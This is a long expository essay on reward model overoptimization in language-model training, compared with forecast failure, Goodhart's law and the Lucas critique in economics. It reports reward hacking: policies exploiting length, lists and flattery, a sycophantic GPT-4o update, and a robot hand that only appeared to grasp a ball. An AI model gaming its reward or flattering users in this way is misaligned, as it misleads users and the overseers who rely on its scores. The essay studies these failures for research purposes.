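| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 5 | 12.5 | 10 | 12.5 | −2.5 |

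True reward peaks when the mean of x is 2 and then declines, while the predicted gain keeps rising. A line fitted to answers from the policy at x = 4 would have a slope of −2 instead of 2, so the old reward model predicts that more detail raises reward there when it actually lowers it. Fitting the original line to preference pairs would make its slope somewhat smaller but still positive.

With a squared term, the reward model could learn the true curve from unlimited reference-policy data and would stay accurate wherever the policy moved. Even the straight line would do little damage if the policy did not move away from the reference policy.

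Ackermann and colleagues illustrate the problem with a two-dimensional example. Their policy chooses a point in a square, and the true reward is a surface with many peaks and valleys. At first the policy draws points from a round normal distribution in the middle of the square. The reward model is a neural network with a single hidden layer of four units, far too small to represent the whole surface. They measure its accuracy as the share of pairs of points that it ranks in the same order as the true reward.

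The network was accurate on points from the initial policy, but its accuracy dropped quickly as the policy changed. True reward rose at first and then fell. When the network was refitted to the same data, with more weight on points the current policy favoured, the policy began to improve again, and after three rounds it was close to the best possible.

This shows that the mechanism can work, but a network of four units was bound to be misspecified. Large reward models can represent much more complicated preferences, and the inequality above doesn't measure how far they fall short. The inequality also compares the old reward model with the best one of the same design, which might itself predict human preferences poorly.

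With a finite dataset, even a reward model of the right form can be wrong about responses that rarely appear in the data. A language model gives every possible response some probability, so unlimited data would eventually include them all, but a dataset of 100,000 comparisons will omit most of the responses a policy might learn to produce.

### Finding the features that matter

A large reward model must also learn which features of a response affect its quality. *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (Higuchi, Kawata and colleagues, 2026) studies this in a single-index model, where each response is a list of d random numbers and the true reward depends only on one weighted sum of them. A two-layer neural network must learn the weights and then how the reward varies with the sum. It is trained on noisy reward values rather than comparisons, which makes the mathematics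 easier.

Higuchi and colleagues train the network by giving high-reward responses more influence, using the same kind of factor, exp(r/β), that turns the reference policy into the optimal one. This can reduce the number of training steps needed to find the weights. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the number of steps grows as d^(p−1), where d is how many numbers represent each response, and p is at least 2 and depends on how the reward varies with the sum. The extra influence can lower p. If d is 1,000, lowering p from 3 to 2 reduces d^(p−1) from a million to a thousand.

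But if β is too low at this stage, a few misleading high-reward examples dominate before the network has found the feature that matters. Higuchi and colleagues prove that a fixed minimum for β is enough to prevent this, however long the list of numbers is. Developers can safely lower β once the network has found that feature.

Even then, accurate predictions on the reference policy's responses do not guarantee a good policy, because dividing by a small β magnifies errors among the highest-scoring responses. Higuchi and colleagues show that the true reward lost through these errors is at most

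(2M / β) × coverage × prediction error,

where M is the largest absolute value of the true reward. The coverage factor is large when the data used for fitting contain few of the responses that the learned policy favours. For the prediction error, they first subtract whatever constant makes the fit best, so a reward model that scores everything ten points too high incurs no penalty. On this point their result describes policy training better than the χ² bound does.

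A lower β makes the policy pursue high rewards more strongly, but it also raises the possible loss. The trade-off gets worse when the weights come from an imperfect reward model's own scores, as they would in most practical systems. The part of the bound that comes from imperfect features then grows as β^−(1+s/2), where s is the number of dimensions the network uses. With s = 10, halving β multiplies that part by 64, not counting any change in coverage. These are worst-case bounds for normally distributed inputs, so the factor of 64 should not be applied to a language model. They still show why checking a reward model only on the reference policy's answers can miss the errors that matter most.

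### Measuring the decline

Researchers had often seen overoptimization, but human judgments were too expensive for them to measure it carefully. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the human judges with a reward model with 6 billion parameters, which they called the gold reward model, and treated its scores as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the response with the higher gold score as the preferred one.

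They set aside 10% of these pairs for testing and used the rest to train smaller reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They optimized a policy against each of these models and tracked its gold score throughout. Some runs used best-of-n sampling, and others used reinforcement learning with PPO, mostly without a KL penalty.

The gold score first rose and then fell. With d = √KL as the measure of distance from the initial policy, two formulas fitted the gain in gold score R well:

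best-of-n sampling: R = d · (a − b · d)
reinforcement learning: R = d · (a − b · log d)

The values of a and b differ between the two methods. In the best-of-n formula, the gain peaks at d = a / (2b) and returns to zero at twice that distance. In the reinforcement learning formula, it peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1) and returns to zero at about 2.7 times that distance. Gao and colleagues point out that the reinforcement learning formula cannot be right at the very start of training, where its slope is infinite.

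The straight-line reward model in the example above gives a true gain of d · (2.83 − d), which is exactly the best-of-n form. A misspecified reward model and a moving policy are therefore enough to produce a curve of this shape, though other mechanisms might too.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data with n up to 1,000, and its predictions were still accurate when they tested it with n up to 60,000. Larger reward models had smaller values of b, so their gold scores peaked later and higher. More training data also helped, but reward models of every size did little better than chance with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less than one with 1.2 billion because it started with a higher score, but both peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

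They also considered whether random noise in the scores could explain the decline. Suppose the score is the true reward plus independent noise, both normally distributed. The expected gain in true reward is then a fixed share of the gain in score, equal to the variance of the true reward divided by the variance of the score. If the true reward and the noise have equal variance, that share is half. Expected true reward would therefore rise more slowly than the score, but it would never fall as the score rose.

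Gao and colleagues therefore attribute most of the fall to responses unlike those in the training data. For example, if longer answers are always better in the training data, a reward model may keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps.

### What later experiments changed

The same rise and fall occurs without a separate reward model. Direct alignment algorithms train the policy on preference pairs without first fitting one. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the formula for reinforcement learning also fits these methods, with GPT-4's judgments in place of gold scores. The formula's typical error was half that of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence. Correcting for answer length did not prevent the decline and may have made it worse.

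The 2022 experiments gave no clear formula for the effect of more preference data, and Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supply one. Their gold model has 70 billion parameters, and the reward models trained on its labels have between 0.6 and 4 billion. They used up to 300,000 comparisons and tested each reward model on 128 new prompts, with 8,192 responses to each. The best achievable gain in gold score grew roughly in proportion to

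√min(log M, K),

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence allowed.

Optimizing a policy against a reward model is like choosing the largest of many random draws from a normal distribution. The largest of n draws is typically about √(2 log n) standard deviations above the mean, so each further improvement takes many more draws. The KL limit, K, restricts how selective the policy can be, and the number of comparisons, M, restricts how many responses it has any information about. Once K is well above log M, moving further from the reference policy brings no benefit. The benefit of extra data also grows slowly, since going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 multiplies √log M by only 1.4.

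When the labels had no noise, the formula accounted for 97% to 99% of the variation in the best gold score as M changed. For the smallest reward model, log M without the square root fitted about equally well, so the evidence for slow growth is stronger than the evidence for the exact formula. The theory also assumes that the quality of one response reveals nothing about the quality of another, but real reward models generalize from the responses they have seen.

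The theory sets a ceiling on the gain but doesn't explain why true reward falls. In this setting, if the reward model were the best possible inference from its data, true reward would level off at the ceiling. The decline in Gao and colleagues' curves must therefore come from reward models that extrapolate badly.

### Habits that policies learned

Policies often raise their scores through surface features of a response. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) lists length, formatting, emojis and certain short runs of words among the patterns that policies exploit. For example, a bulleted list can make an answer easier to read, so a reward model might learn from sensible comparisons to favour lists. If the reference policy seldom broke whole answers into lists, tests on its responses would barely reveal the error. The error would become serious only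 once the policy made such answers common.

These habits can be hard to separate from real improvement. When Huang and colleagues trained a language model with 3 billion parameters using RLOO, an ordinary training method, its answers became 43% longer. Its win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a test that compares chatbot answers, rose from 15.8% to 26.0%. After a correction for length, the win rate still rose, but by less, from 15.5% to 21.9%. The model's score on another test, MT-Bench, stayed at 6.4.

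A policy can keep these habits even when the reward model has access to its earlier replies and could detect the repetition. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) tests this with a policy that talks to simulated patients. When the policy was trained on single replies, it often began them with "Okay". It was then trained to write up to four replies per conversation, and the reward model scored each one with the earlier replies in view. The policy still exploited some of the same weaknesses, such as asking several questions at once or offering the patient a set of options.

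### What a gold model leaves out

Experiments with a gold model measure only part of the error. If g is the gold score, then

r − r\* = (r − g) + (g − r\*).

Researchers can calculate r − g for as many responses as they like, but they cannot observe g − r\*, the gold model's own error. If the small reward model and the gold model both overrate confident answers by the same amount, r − g is zero, and a policy that learns to sound confident will appear harmless. Gao and colleagues used GPT-3 designs for both models, and they acknowledge that strong correlation between reward models could limit how well their results apply in practice.

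The gold model may also become less accurate as the policy's responses move away from those in the gold model's training data. Its score could then fall when the responses have not become worse, or rise when they have. Using a more capable model as the judge, as Ackermann and colleagues did in one experiment with GPT-4.1 nano, may reduce this error, but measuring the error would still require human judgments.

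The labels can also misrepresent what people want. Gao and colleagues mention a robot hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it was grasping a ball without grasping it. Experiments that treat the labels as the truth can't detect such errors.

Human labels are also less reliable than a gold model's. When Aouad and colleagues added random noise that reversed about a third of the labels, the best gold score still grew at roughly the same slow rate. But real annotators may disagree because they want different things, or share a bias toward a certain style, and neither effect averages out as random noise does. Aouad and colleagues leave tests with human preferences and with policies trained by reinforcement learning to future work.

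## Which kind of break a reward model suffers

As training continues, the mean error of an overoptimized reward model keeps growing in one direction. Forecast errors are also one-sided after a location shift, so an economist who saw only the reward model's errors would probably conclude that its mean was out of date. Correcting the mean would solve most of the problem for a forecasting model, but for a reward model it would not change the trained policy.

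### Errors that training ignores

A reward model's error has two parts. The level error is the same for every response to a prompt, and the ranking error differs between those responses. Suppose three answers have true rewards of 1, 2 and 3, and the reward model scores them 6, 7 and 9. All three scores are at least 5 points too high, which is a level error. The third is too high by another point, which is a ranking error even though the answers are in the right order.

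Adding a constant c(x) to every score for prompt x leaves the Bradley-Terry probabilities unchanged, and it has no effect on the optimal policy either. With a KL penalty, that policy gives response y the probability

π₀(y | x) · exp([r(x, y) + c(x)] / β) / Σ π₀(y′ | x) · exp([r(x, y′) + c(x)] / β),

where the sum runs over all responses y′. The factor exp(c(x) / β) multiplies both the numerator and the denominator, so it cancels.

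*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) relies on this result to train a policy on preference pairs without fitting a separate reward model. It calls two reward functions equivalent if they differ only by a function of the prompt, and shows that equivalent functions imply the same preferences and the same optimal policy. Working backwards from an optimal policy gives

r(x, y) = β · log[π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)] + β · log Z(x).

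Calculating Z(x) for a language model would take a great deal of computation, but Z(x) depends only on the prompt, so it cancels in any comparison between two responses to the same prompt.

Researchers can therefore set the level of the scores by convention. After their experiments had finished, Gao and colleagues shifted each reward model's scores so that the initial policy averaged zero, which made the curves comparable.

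The level still matters to a developer who uses the average score to judge the policy, or who compares scores across prompts to find the questions the policy handles worst. A large level error can also make policy-gradient training noisier if the algorithm subtracts no baseline, but it does not change the policy that training moves toward.

### Errors that change its direction

To see the effect of ranking errors, let λ = 1/β and write the optimal policy as π_λ, which is proportional to π₀ · exp(λ · r). At λ = 0 this is the reference policy, and as λ rises the policy favours high scores more strongly. The derivative of log π_λ(y | x) with respect to λ is r(x, y) minus the policy's average score for that prompt. For any quantity f that depends on the prompt and response, it follows that

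d/dλ E[f] = E[f · (r − E[r])] = Cov(f, r).

The covariance is between responses to the same prompt, averaged over prompts. If f is the score itself, the covariance is a variance, so the average score never falls. If f is the true reward r\*, the result is

d/dλ E[r\*] = Cov(r\*, r).

True reward rises while its covariance with the score is positive and falls once the covariance turns negative. *Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment* (Gaikwad, 2025) states this result and notes that the score can keep rising while true reward stalls or declines. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) derives the result for soft best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses and picks one with probability proportional to exp(λ · score). The covariance is zero at any interior peak of true reward.

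The covariance can also be written in terms of pairs. If y and y′ are two independent responses from the current policy to the same prompt, then

Cov(r\*, r) = ½ · E[(r(y) − r(y′)) · (r\*(y) − r\*(y′))].

Any level error cancels in the first bracket. A pair raises the covariance if the reward model orders it correctly and lowers it if the order is wrong. Each pair counts in proportion to both its gap in score and its gap in true reward. The pairs come from the current policy, so the covariance for a fixed reward model can be positive early in training and negative later.

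If a reward model ranked every pair of answers correctly, true reward would never fall as λ increased, however wrong the distances between scores were, but it could still fall if the policy changed in some other way. Suppose three answers have true rewards of 0, 1 and 10 and scores of 0, 9 and 10. A policy that gives the first and third equally often averages 5 in both score and true reward. If it switches to always giving the second, its score rises to 9 and its true reward drops to 1.

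Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a proxy reward unhackable if raising it can never lower true reward. They find that, over all stochastic policies, a proxy can be unhackable only if one of the two rewards is constant. Aouad and colleagues describe the finding slightly differently, saying that the two rewards must rank all policies identically, apart from trivial cases. A reward model fitted to human comparisons is unlikely to meet that condition, so it matters whether training reaches policies for which the covariance is negative.

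At first it usually doesn't. According to *Steered Not Stirred* (2026), when λ is small, the KL divergence between the policy tilted toward the true reward and the one tilted toward the reward model is about

(λ² / 2) · Var(r\* − r),

where the variance is over responses from the starting distribution. The mean of the error does not appear. The same work shows that if a reward model predicts true reward more accurately than the best constant does, a small enough λ will improve true reward. This follows from the identity

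Cov(r\*, r) = ½ · [Var(r\*) + Var(r) − Var(r\* − r)],

because beating the best constant means that the variance of the error is less than the variance of the true reward.

The guarantee holds only for small changes in policy. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) describes a traffic simulation in which a policy earned high proxy reward by making cars stop indefinitely on on-ramps. Human drivers rarely do that, so the correlation between proxy and true reward in ordinary driving provided no evidence about whether the two would agree on such behavior.

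Khalaf and colleagues show that errors on a small share of responses are enough to hurt best-of-n sampling. They generated 60,000 responses to a single prompt and set the true reward equal to the score, except among the highest-scoring responses, where true reward fell as the score rose. Even when only the top 5% were affected, the soft version with a well-chosen λ earned about 10% more true reward than best-of-n sampling once n reached roughly 50. To choose λ, they needed true rewards for a sample of responses.

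Khalaf and colleagues also state that true reward can change direction at most once as optimization gets stronger. This appears to require that true reward also change direction at most once as the score rises. Suppose scores are uniform between 0 and 1, and true reward is 1 for scores from 0.5 to 0.6 and above 0.99, and 0 otherwise. Average true reward is then 0.110 at λ = 0, 0.117 at λ = 1, 0.103 at λ = 5 and 0.632 at λ = 100. A first decline in true reward therefore doesn't prove that optimization has passed the best policy.

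### An example with quality and length

Suppose two features determine the value of an answer, quality q and length l. Under the reference policy they are independent, each normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. The true reward is

r\* = q + l − 0.25 · l².

People like some extra detail, but beyond a length of 2 each addition makes the answer worse. The reward model can fit only a linear function, and with unlimited data from the reference policy the best one is

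r = q + l − 0.25.

The reward model is exactly right about quality, and its errors average zero under the reference policy. Training with strength λ moves the means of both quality and length to λ and leaves their variances at 1.

| λ | Average score | Average true reward | Mean error | Cov(r\*, r) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.25 | −0.25 | 0 | 2 |
| 2 | 3.75 | 2.75 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 7.75 | 3.75 | 4 | 0 |
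| 6 | 11.75 | 2.75 | 9 | −1 |
| 8 | 15.75 | −0.25 | 16 | −2 |

True reward peaks at λ = 4 and returns to its starting value at λ = 8, by which point the score has risen by 16 points. Quality always contributes 1 to the covariance, and length contributes 1 − λ/2. Between λ = 2 and λ = 4, the extra length already reduces true reward, but the total still rises because the gains from quality are larger.

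The KL divergence from the reference policy is λ², so the distance d = √KL equals λ, and the gain in true reward is 2d − 0.25d². This gain has the same form as in the earlier one-variable example, which is the form Gao and colleagues fitted to best-of-n sampling.

Suppose a developer measures the mean error of 4 at λ = 4 and subtracts 4 from every score. The average score becomes 3.75, which is correct. The policy does not change, because the corrected reward model still gives longer answers higher scores by the same amount. If the developer then lowers the KL penalty until λ = 8, the average corrected score will be 11.75 and the average true reward −0.25.

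Refitting the slope does help. If the developer takes small steps and refits the line to the current policy's responses after each one, the slope on length becomes 1 − m/2, where m is the current mean length. The slope reaches zero at m = 2, so length stops growing there, or earlier if a penalty still pulls the policy toward the original reference. With length at 2 and quality still at 4, true reward is 4.75, one point above the best the frozen line could achieve. The refitted reward model is still a straight line, but its slope is now correct for the policy's current responses.

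### Why the forecasting result reverses

Errors in the mean cause the lasting damage in forecasting, while errors in the slope matter little. When a reward model is used to train a policy, errors in its slope can reverse the effect of further training, but errors in its level have no effect.

Part of the reason is that slope errors have different effects in the two settings. In an economy, a slope error multiplies the gap between the latest figure and its mean, which averages zero. In a reward model, it multiplies the gap between the current policy's average response and the reference policy's. Training pushes that gap in one direction for as long as doing so raises the score.

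In the example, the true reward from length rises by λ − 0.25λ² as mean length goes from 0 to λ, so the reward model's slope is too steep by an average of 0.25λ over that range. Multiplying this slope error by λ gives 0.25λ², the mean error in the table. The apparent location shift therefore results from a slope error and a policy that keeps moving.

Forecasters can face the same problem with open models, which take some inputs, such as commodity prices, from outside the model. A reward model similarly receives the whole response as an input rather than predicting it. Hendry and Mizon (2011), in *An Open-model Forecast-error Taxonomy*, consider an open model that was correct until the forecast began, has no constant term, and receives the true future values of its inputs. They show that a change in slope alone can still cause forecast failure if the inputs have a non-zero mean.

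One of their simulated equations was

y(t) = 0.5 · y(t−1) + z(t) + ε(t),

where z is the outside input and the noise has a variance of 1. After 100 periods, the coefficient rose from 0.5 to 0.75. When z averaged zero, the forecasts stayed within their usual error bands. When z averaged 5, they failed clearly, whether or not the model included z. In that case y had averaged 10 before the break, so the first forecast was too low by 0.25 × 10 = 2.5 on average. The error would grow to 5 as y approached its new mean of 20.

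Slope breaks are therefore harmless only if the variables are centred on zero or the constant changes to offset the break. A reward model's inputs can be centred on zero under the reference policy, but their mean moves away from zero as the policy trains.

The reason also lies in what people use the model for. Clements and Hendry warn that slope breaks may barely affect forecasts but could seriously distort economic policy if governments relied on the wrong partial derivatives. A partial derivative measures how much an outcome changes when one input changes and the others stay fixed. They regard forecasting as fundamentally different from policy, which requires knowledge of causes and parameters that stay constant when the policymaker acts.

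Policy training uses a reward model the way a government uses an economic model. It changes the responses according to how the score varies with them. At λ = 4 in the example, the derivative of the score with respect to length is 1, while the derivative of the true reward at the mean length is −1. A government with this fault in its model would keep increasing a subsidy after it had begun to do harm. Higuchi and colleagues also reject the idea that reward modeling is only a prediction problem.

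The econometric ranking of breaks still applies when developers want to know how good the current policy is, because they need to forecast its average true reward. To decide which way to move the policy, they need a reward model with the right slopes, and a record of accurate average forecasts is weak evidence that the model has them.

### Which ranking errors matter

Not all ranking errors do harm. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, study policy-gradient training on one prompt with a finite set of responses. In the simplest version, where the responses share no features, the training algorithm changes each response's logit, the number that determines its probability, at the rate

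π(y) · [r(y) − E_π(r)].

A response gains probability only if its score is above the policy's average, and it gains slowly if the policy rarely gives it. Shang and colleagues conclude that two kinds of error are usually benign. The first is an error in how far a poor response scores below the initial average, because the response will lose probability anyway. The second is an error on a response that is very unlikely at the start.

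In this second result, the starting probability at which errors count as negligible shrinks exponentially with training time, so an error on a rare response can be harmless early in training and serious later. The result is therefore compatible with the evidence that policies exploit rare responses, and it offers little protection in a long run.

Some reward model errors speed up training. In one simulation, the best response had a true reward of 1, a mediocre one had 0.8 and all the others had −1. When the mediocre response was much more likely at the start, training on the true reward first concentrated the policy on that response and then stalled. A reward model that wrongly gave the mediocre response −1 led the policy to the best response sooner. Shang and colleagues prove that the time saved can be arbitrarily large.

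The advantage arises because gradient training is slow. A policy that solved the KL-penalized problem exactly could not benefit from such errors, because tilting by the true reward gives the highest true reward possible for a given KL divergence.

They also found a related effect in a real language model with 1.7 billion parameters, which they trained to satisfy two constraints in each answer. When one constraint was much easier at the start of training, giving half credit for satisfying either one could lead the model to learn only the easier one. Rewarding only answers that satisfied both constraints sometimes taught it both, though half credit worked better for some pairs of constraints.

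These results help explain why ranking accuracy, the usual test of a reward model, is a poor guide to training. It is the share of comparisons that the reward model gets right, and it counts every mistake equally. Shang and colleagues trained four small language models against 13 reward models each, treating another reward model's scores as the true reward. They tested a modified accuracy measure that ignores mistakes on responses scoring below the policy's average. It usually predicted the gain in true reward better than ordinary accuracy did, but the correlation stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. Giving more weight to responses the policy was likely to produce did not consistently help.

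The covariance formula suggests one reason for the weak correlation. Researchers calculated these measures before training, but the covariance that determines the outcome of later steps depends on responses the policy had not yet learned to give.

### Three causes of the same decline

In the length example, people's preferences stay fixed and only the responses change. An economist would say the data-generating process has not broken. The reward model was wrong about long answers from the start, but the reference policy gave too few of them for the mistake to matter. New comparisons of the policy's current answers can correct the error, as refitting did above.

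Preferences can also change, or developers can start serving people whose preferences differ from the original raters'. Either is a break in the process itself, and it can do harm before the policy has moved. Suppose people come to dislike length after developers fit the reward model, and the true reward becomes q − l − 0.25 · l². The covariance of true reward with the old score is −0.5λ, so true reward declines as soon as training begins.

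If people become harder to please and value every answer one point less, the reward model's scores are all one point too high, but this level error doesn't affect training. Developers can detect a change in relative preferences by asking people to compare the reference policy's old responses again. That test would not reveal a problem that comes only from new responses.

The remaining possibility is that the labels never measured the goal. In *Over-Optimization and RLHF's Bad Reputation*, a lecture on training with human feedback, Lambert treats this as central to the subject. He contrasts overoptimization with overfitting, in which a model memorizes its training examples and does worse on new ones from the same task. An overoptimized policy learns to score higher on the reward model, even on prompts held out from training. But a higher score is not the same as user satisfaction, so he calls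 overoptimization a problem of measurement, not generalization.

Suppose we change the example so that raters always choose according to q + l, because longer answers look more thorough, while the value people actually get from an answer is still q + l − 0.25 · l². The straight-line reward model now predicts the raters' choices perfectly for every policy. The policy, the scores and the true rewards are the same as in the table, so true reward still peaks at λ = 4. But refitting the model now gives the same line, however many new comparisons the developer collects. Someone looking only at a curve of true reward against distance could not tell this case from the original one.

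More data of the same kind may not help even in principle. Gaikwad considers two possible worlds that differ in which answer is better on a share α of prompts, where people's labels lean slightly one way. With n comparisons, he finds that the expected loss in the worse of the two worlds is at least

(γ / 4) · exp(−n · α · κ),

where γ is the cost of choosing the wrong answers and κ increases with the strength of the lean. This bound falls as n grows, but only because the derivation assumes that the two worlds produce different labels. If people choose a worse answer in one world exactly as often as they choose that same answer in the other world, where it is better, the labels are identical. No number of comparisons could then tell the worlds apart.

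Lambert's view does not fit every case. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the gold model supplied both the labels and the goal, so the labels measured the goal perfectly. The gold score still fell, because the smaller reward models failed to generalize to the responses the policy learned to give.

Much of the disagreement is about which model failed to generalize. Lambert is right that the policy can earn high scores on new prompts, so it has not simply memorized its training data. But the reward model can still fail on new kinds of response. Lambert himself cites a list of error sources by John Schulman, who worked on the gold-model experiments. The list includes reward models that cannot fit preferences exactly and reward models that overfit their own training data, both of which can occur even when the labels are good.

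He also describes a test by Anthropic that detects one kind of fault but misses the other. Researchers split a set of preference data in half and trained a 52-billion-parameter reward model on each half. They then trained a policy against one reward model and scored it with both. If the first score rises and the second does not, the policy is exploiting errors peculiar to the first reward model. If the raters in both halves liked flattery, the test would miss it, because both scores would rise as the policy learned to flatter.

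The clearest evidence for Lambert's position is an update to GPT-4o that OpenAI released on 25 April 2025 and withdrew three days later. It made the model agree with almost anything users said. The training had included a reward model based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which outweighed the main rewards. The update did well in offline tests, and users in a trial preferred it. Some expert testers felt that something was off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy, the habit of telling people what they want to hear. Because the trial users liked the update, refitting the reward model to their latest choices would probably have made the problem worse.

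## When the policy itself causes the break

Most of the breaks that Clements and Hendry study come from events outside the forecasting model, such as the passage of the Building Societies Act or Russia's invasion of Ukraine. In reinforcement learning, however, the reward model's own scores cause the break.

Economists faced a similar problem when governments used a statistical relationship to steer the economy and the relationship then changed. Two papers from the mid-1970s made the problem famous.

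### Monetary targets that stopped working

In the early 1970s, central banks began to set targets for the money supply to control inflation. Each country tended to target the measure of money that had shown the most stable relationship with national income. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down. Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, looks back on this in *Goodhart's law* (2018), a reposted first-person account. The oil shock and the property boom explained some of the breakdown, but the measures chosen as targets seemed to have failed worst. At a conference in Sydney in 1975, Goodhart remarked that a statistical pattern "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes".

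Britain adopted a new approach to monetary management in 1971, and Goodhart (1984), in *Problems of Monetary Management*, calls the experience that followed troublesome. According to a Bank of England article, *A transactions demand for money*, every earlier equation for the demand for money appeared to break down from about 1972.

Goodhart meant his law as a joke and based it on limited observation, and there are other ways to explain what he saw. If a country picks the relationship that looks most stable, part of that stability is probably luck, so the relationship will tend to deteriorate more than the others even if nobody uses it as a target. But luck alone would only make it about as stable as the others, and Goodhart gives no figures showing whether the targeted measures became less stable than that.

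The equations may also have left out a relevant variable. In *Financial Innovation, Inflation and the Stability of the Demand for Broad Money*, Taylor estimated an equation for 1964 to 1985 that included the interest rate on new high-interest chequing accounts. It showed no instability from the 1971 reforms and forecast well for twenty quarters beyond its sample. In *What is Goodhart's Law?*, Steele (1999) interprets the law as describing relationships that are real but depend on the institutions of the time. On that reading, an equation that accounts for the institutions can still hold when they change.

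### Lucas's critique

Robert Lucas, in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), supplied the theory that Goodhart's remark lacked. Economists at the time estimated models of the form

y(t+1) = F(y(t), x(t), θ, ε(t)),

where y describes the economy, x includes the government's actions, θ is a set of parameters and ε is noise. To compare two government policies, they put different values of x into the model. This works only if θ stays the same when x changes. But θ summarizes the decisions of households and firms, which depend on what they expect the government to do. If the government follows a different rule, they will decide differently, and θ will change.

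One of Lucas's examples is a tax credit for firms that buy equipment. A permanent credit makes equipment cheaper now, but it also lowers the value of used equipment next year, because buyers can still get new equipment at the discount. A credit that will soon end doesn't have this drawback, so firms rush to buy. Existing estimates missed this difference because they treated every credit as permanent. With a 14% cost of capital and 15% annual depreciation, Lucas calculates that a frequent but short-lived credit could raise desired equipment about seven times as much as a permanent one. For a credit that is typically absent for five years and then available for one, the ratio is about 4.5.

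His example about inflation is closer to the problem with reward models. Suppliers produce more when prices rise faster than they expected, so output is

y(t) = yₙ + a · [Δp(t) − π] + noise,

where yₙ is normal output, Δp is inflation and π is the inflation rate that people have come to expect. Suppose a is 0.5 and inflation has averaged 2% for years. An economist who fits a line to the data will find that each extra point of inflation goes with 0.5% more output, and the line will fit well. If the government relies on this and raises inflation to 6%, the line predicts a 2% gain in output. Once people expect 6%, the gain is zero.

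Lucas praised the models' record in short-term forecasting, but he argued that this success was no evidence that they could predict the effects of a new government policy.

### A relationship that survives intervention

The inflation example is one case of a general formula. Let z be a variable that the government can influence, with mean m. When z fluctuates around its mean, y changes by b for each unit of z. When the government moves the mean itself, average y changes by c per unit. Then

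y = constant + (c − b) · m + b · z + noise.

While m stays the same, a regression finds the slope b, and the term (c − b) · m is part of the constant. If the government changes m, that term changes too, which causes a location shift in the regression. The relationship holds after the change only if b and c are equal, and in Lucas's example b is 0.5 and c is zero.

Econometricians call a variable z that passes this test super exogenous. The relationship must contain the parameters that the user needs, and those parameters must have no link to the parameters of the process that produces z and must stay constant when government policy changes that process. Engle, Hendry and Richard set out this idea in 1983. Castle, Hendry and Martinez (2016) use it in *Policy Analysis, Forediction, and Forecast Failure* to work out what happens when a central bank acts on a faulty forecast.

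Suppose the bank raises its interest rate by δ to reduce inflation. Its model was correct in the past, when each point on the rate changed inflation by k. At the moment the bank acts, the economy changes, so that mean inflation moves from μ to μ₁ and the effect of the rate from k to k₁. The average forecast error is then

(μ₁ − μ) + (k₁ − k) · δ.

The change in slope from k to k₁ biases the forecast only if the bank changes the rate. It then produces an error in the mean even if μ₁ equals μ. For example, suppose the bank expects each one-point rise in the rate to lower inflation by 1 point, but the true effect is now only 0.25. If it raises the rate by two points, inflation will be 1.5 points higher than it predicted. The same error would occur with no change in the economy if the bank's model had the wrong slope from the start.

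Castle and colleagues conclude that such an error invalidates the decision as well as the forecast, because the decision was based on the forecast. They compare it with Apollo 13. The explosion on board made NASA's predicted arrival time on the moon badly wrong. This cast no doubt on Newton's laws, but the mission plan was no longer valid.

### Checking before the government acts

An economist can look for this weakness in advance if the government has moved z before. Castle and colleagues propose a two-stage test. In the first stage, the economist models z alone and looks for sudden shifts in its mean, using a step indicator for every date in the sample. Each indicator is a variable that equals one up to its date and zero afterwards. Because there are as many indicators as observations, the economist tries them in blocks and keeps the statistically significant ones.

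The second stage adds the surviving indicators to the equation that explains y by z. If the relationship is invariant, a shift in the process that generates z affects y only through z, so the indicators add no explanatory power. If they improve the fit, the relationship changed when that process changed.

In simulations with a 1% significance level, the second stage gave false alarms 0.6% to 1.1% of the time, even when the mean or variance of z had shifted sharply. To measure how often it caught real failures, Castle and colleagues used samples of 100 periods with a shift in z after period 80. The slope b was 2, and c ranged from 0.75 to 1.75.

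| Shift in z, in standard deviations | Detected when c = 0.75 | Detected when c = 1.5 | Detected when c = 1.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92% | 57% | 13% |
| 2 | 100% | 99% | 60% |
| 4 | 100% | 100% | 91% |

A test given the date of the shift would have done only slightly better in most of these cases, but for the smallest shift with c = 1.75 it would have caught 27% instead of 13%.

The test relies on past interventions, so it can't reveal a weakness if z has never changed. The simulations also cover only simple equations with a single shift. Step indicators can miss a change in slope that leaves the means unchanged, and Castle and colleagues suggest multiplying the indicators by z to detect it. In one artificial data set, this version found a change in slope that was barely visible on a graph.

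### How much the critique has mattered

Lucas's logic is widely accepted, but it does not establish how large the effect is. *Assessing the Lucas Critique in Monetary Policy Models* (Rudebusch, 2002) starts from a puzzle in American data. Economists had found clear changes in how the Federal Reserve set interest rates, yet simple models that ignored expectations often seemed stable across those changes.

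Rudebusch simulated economies in which people looked ahead and understood the central bank's rule, so a simple model without expectations was wrong by construction. Each simulated history had 120 quarters under one rule and 120 under another, with rules based on estimates of the Federal Reserve's behavior. Tests at the 5% level rejected the simple model's stability in a median of 6% of histories and never in more than 15.8%, even though they used the actual date of the rule change. When Rudebusch roughly doubled the economy's sensitivity to interest rates, the highest rejection rate rose to 45%.

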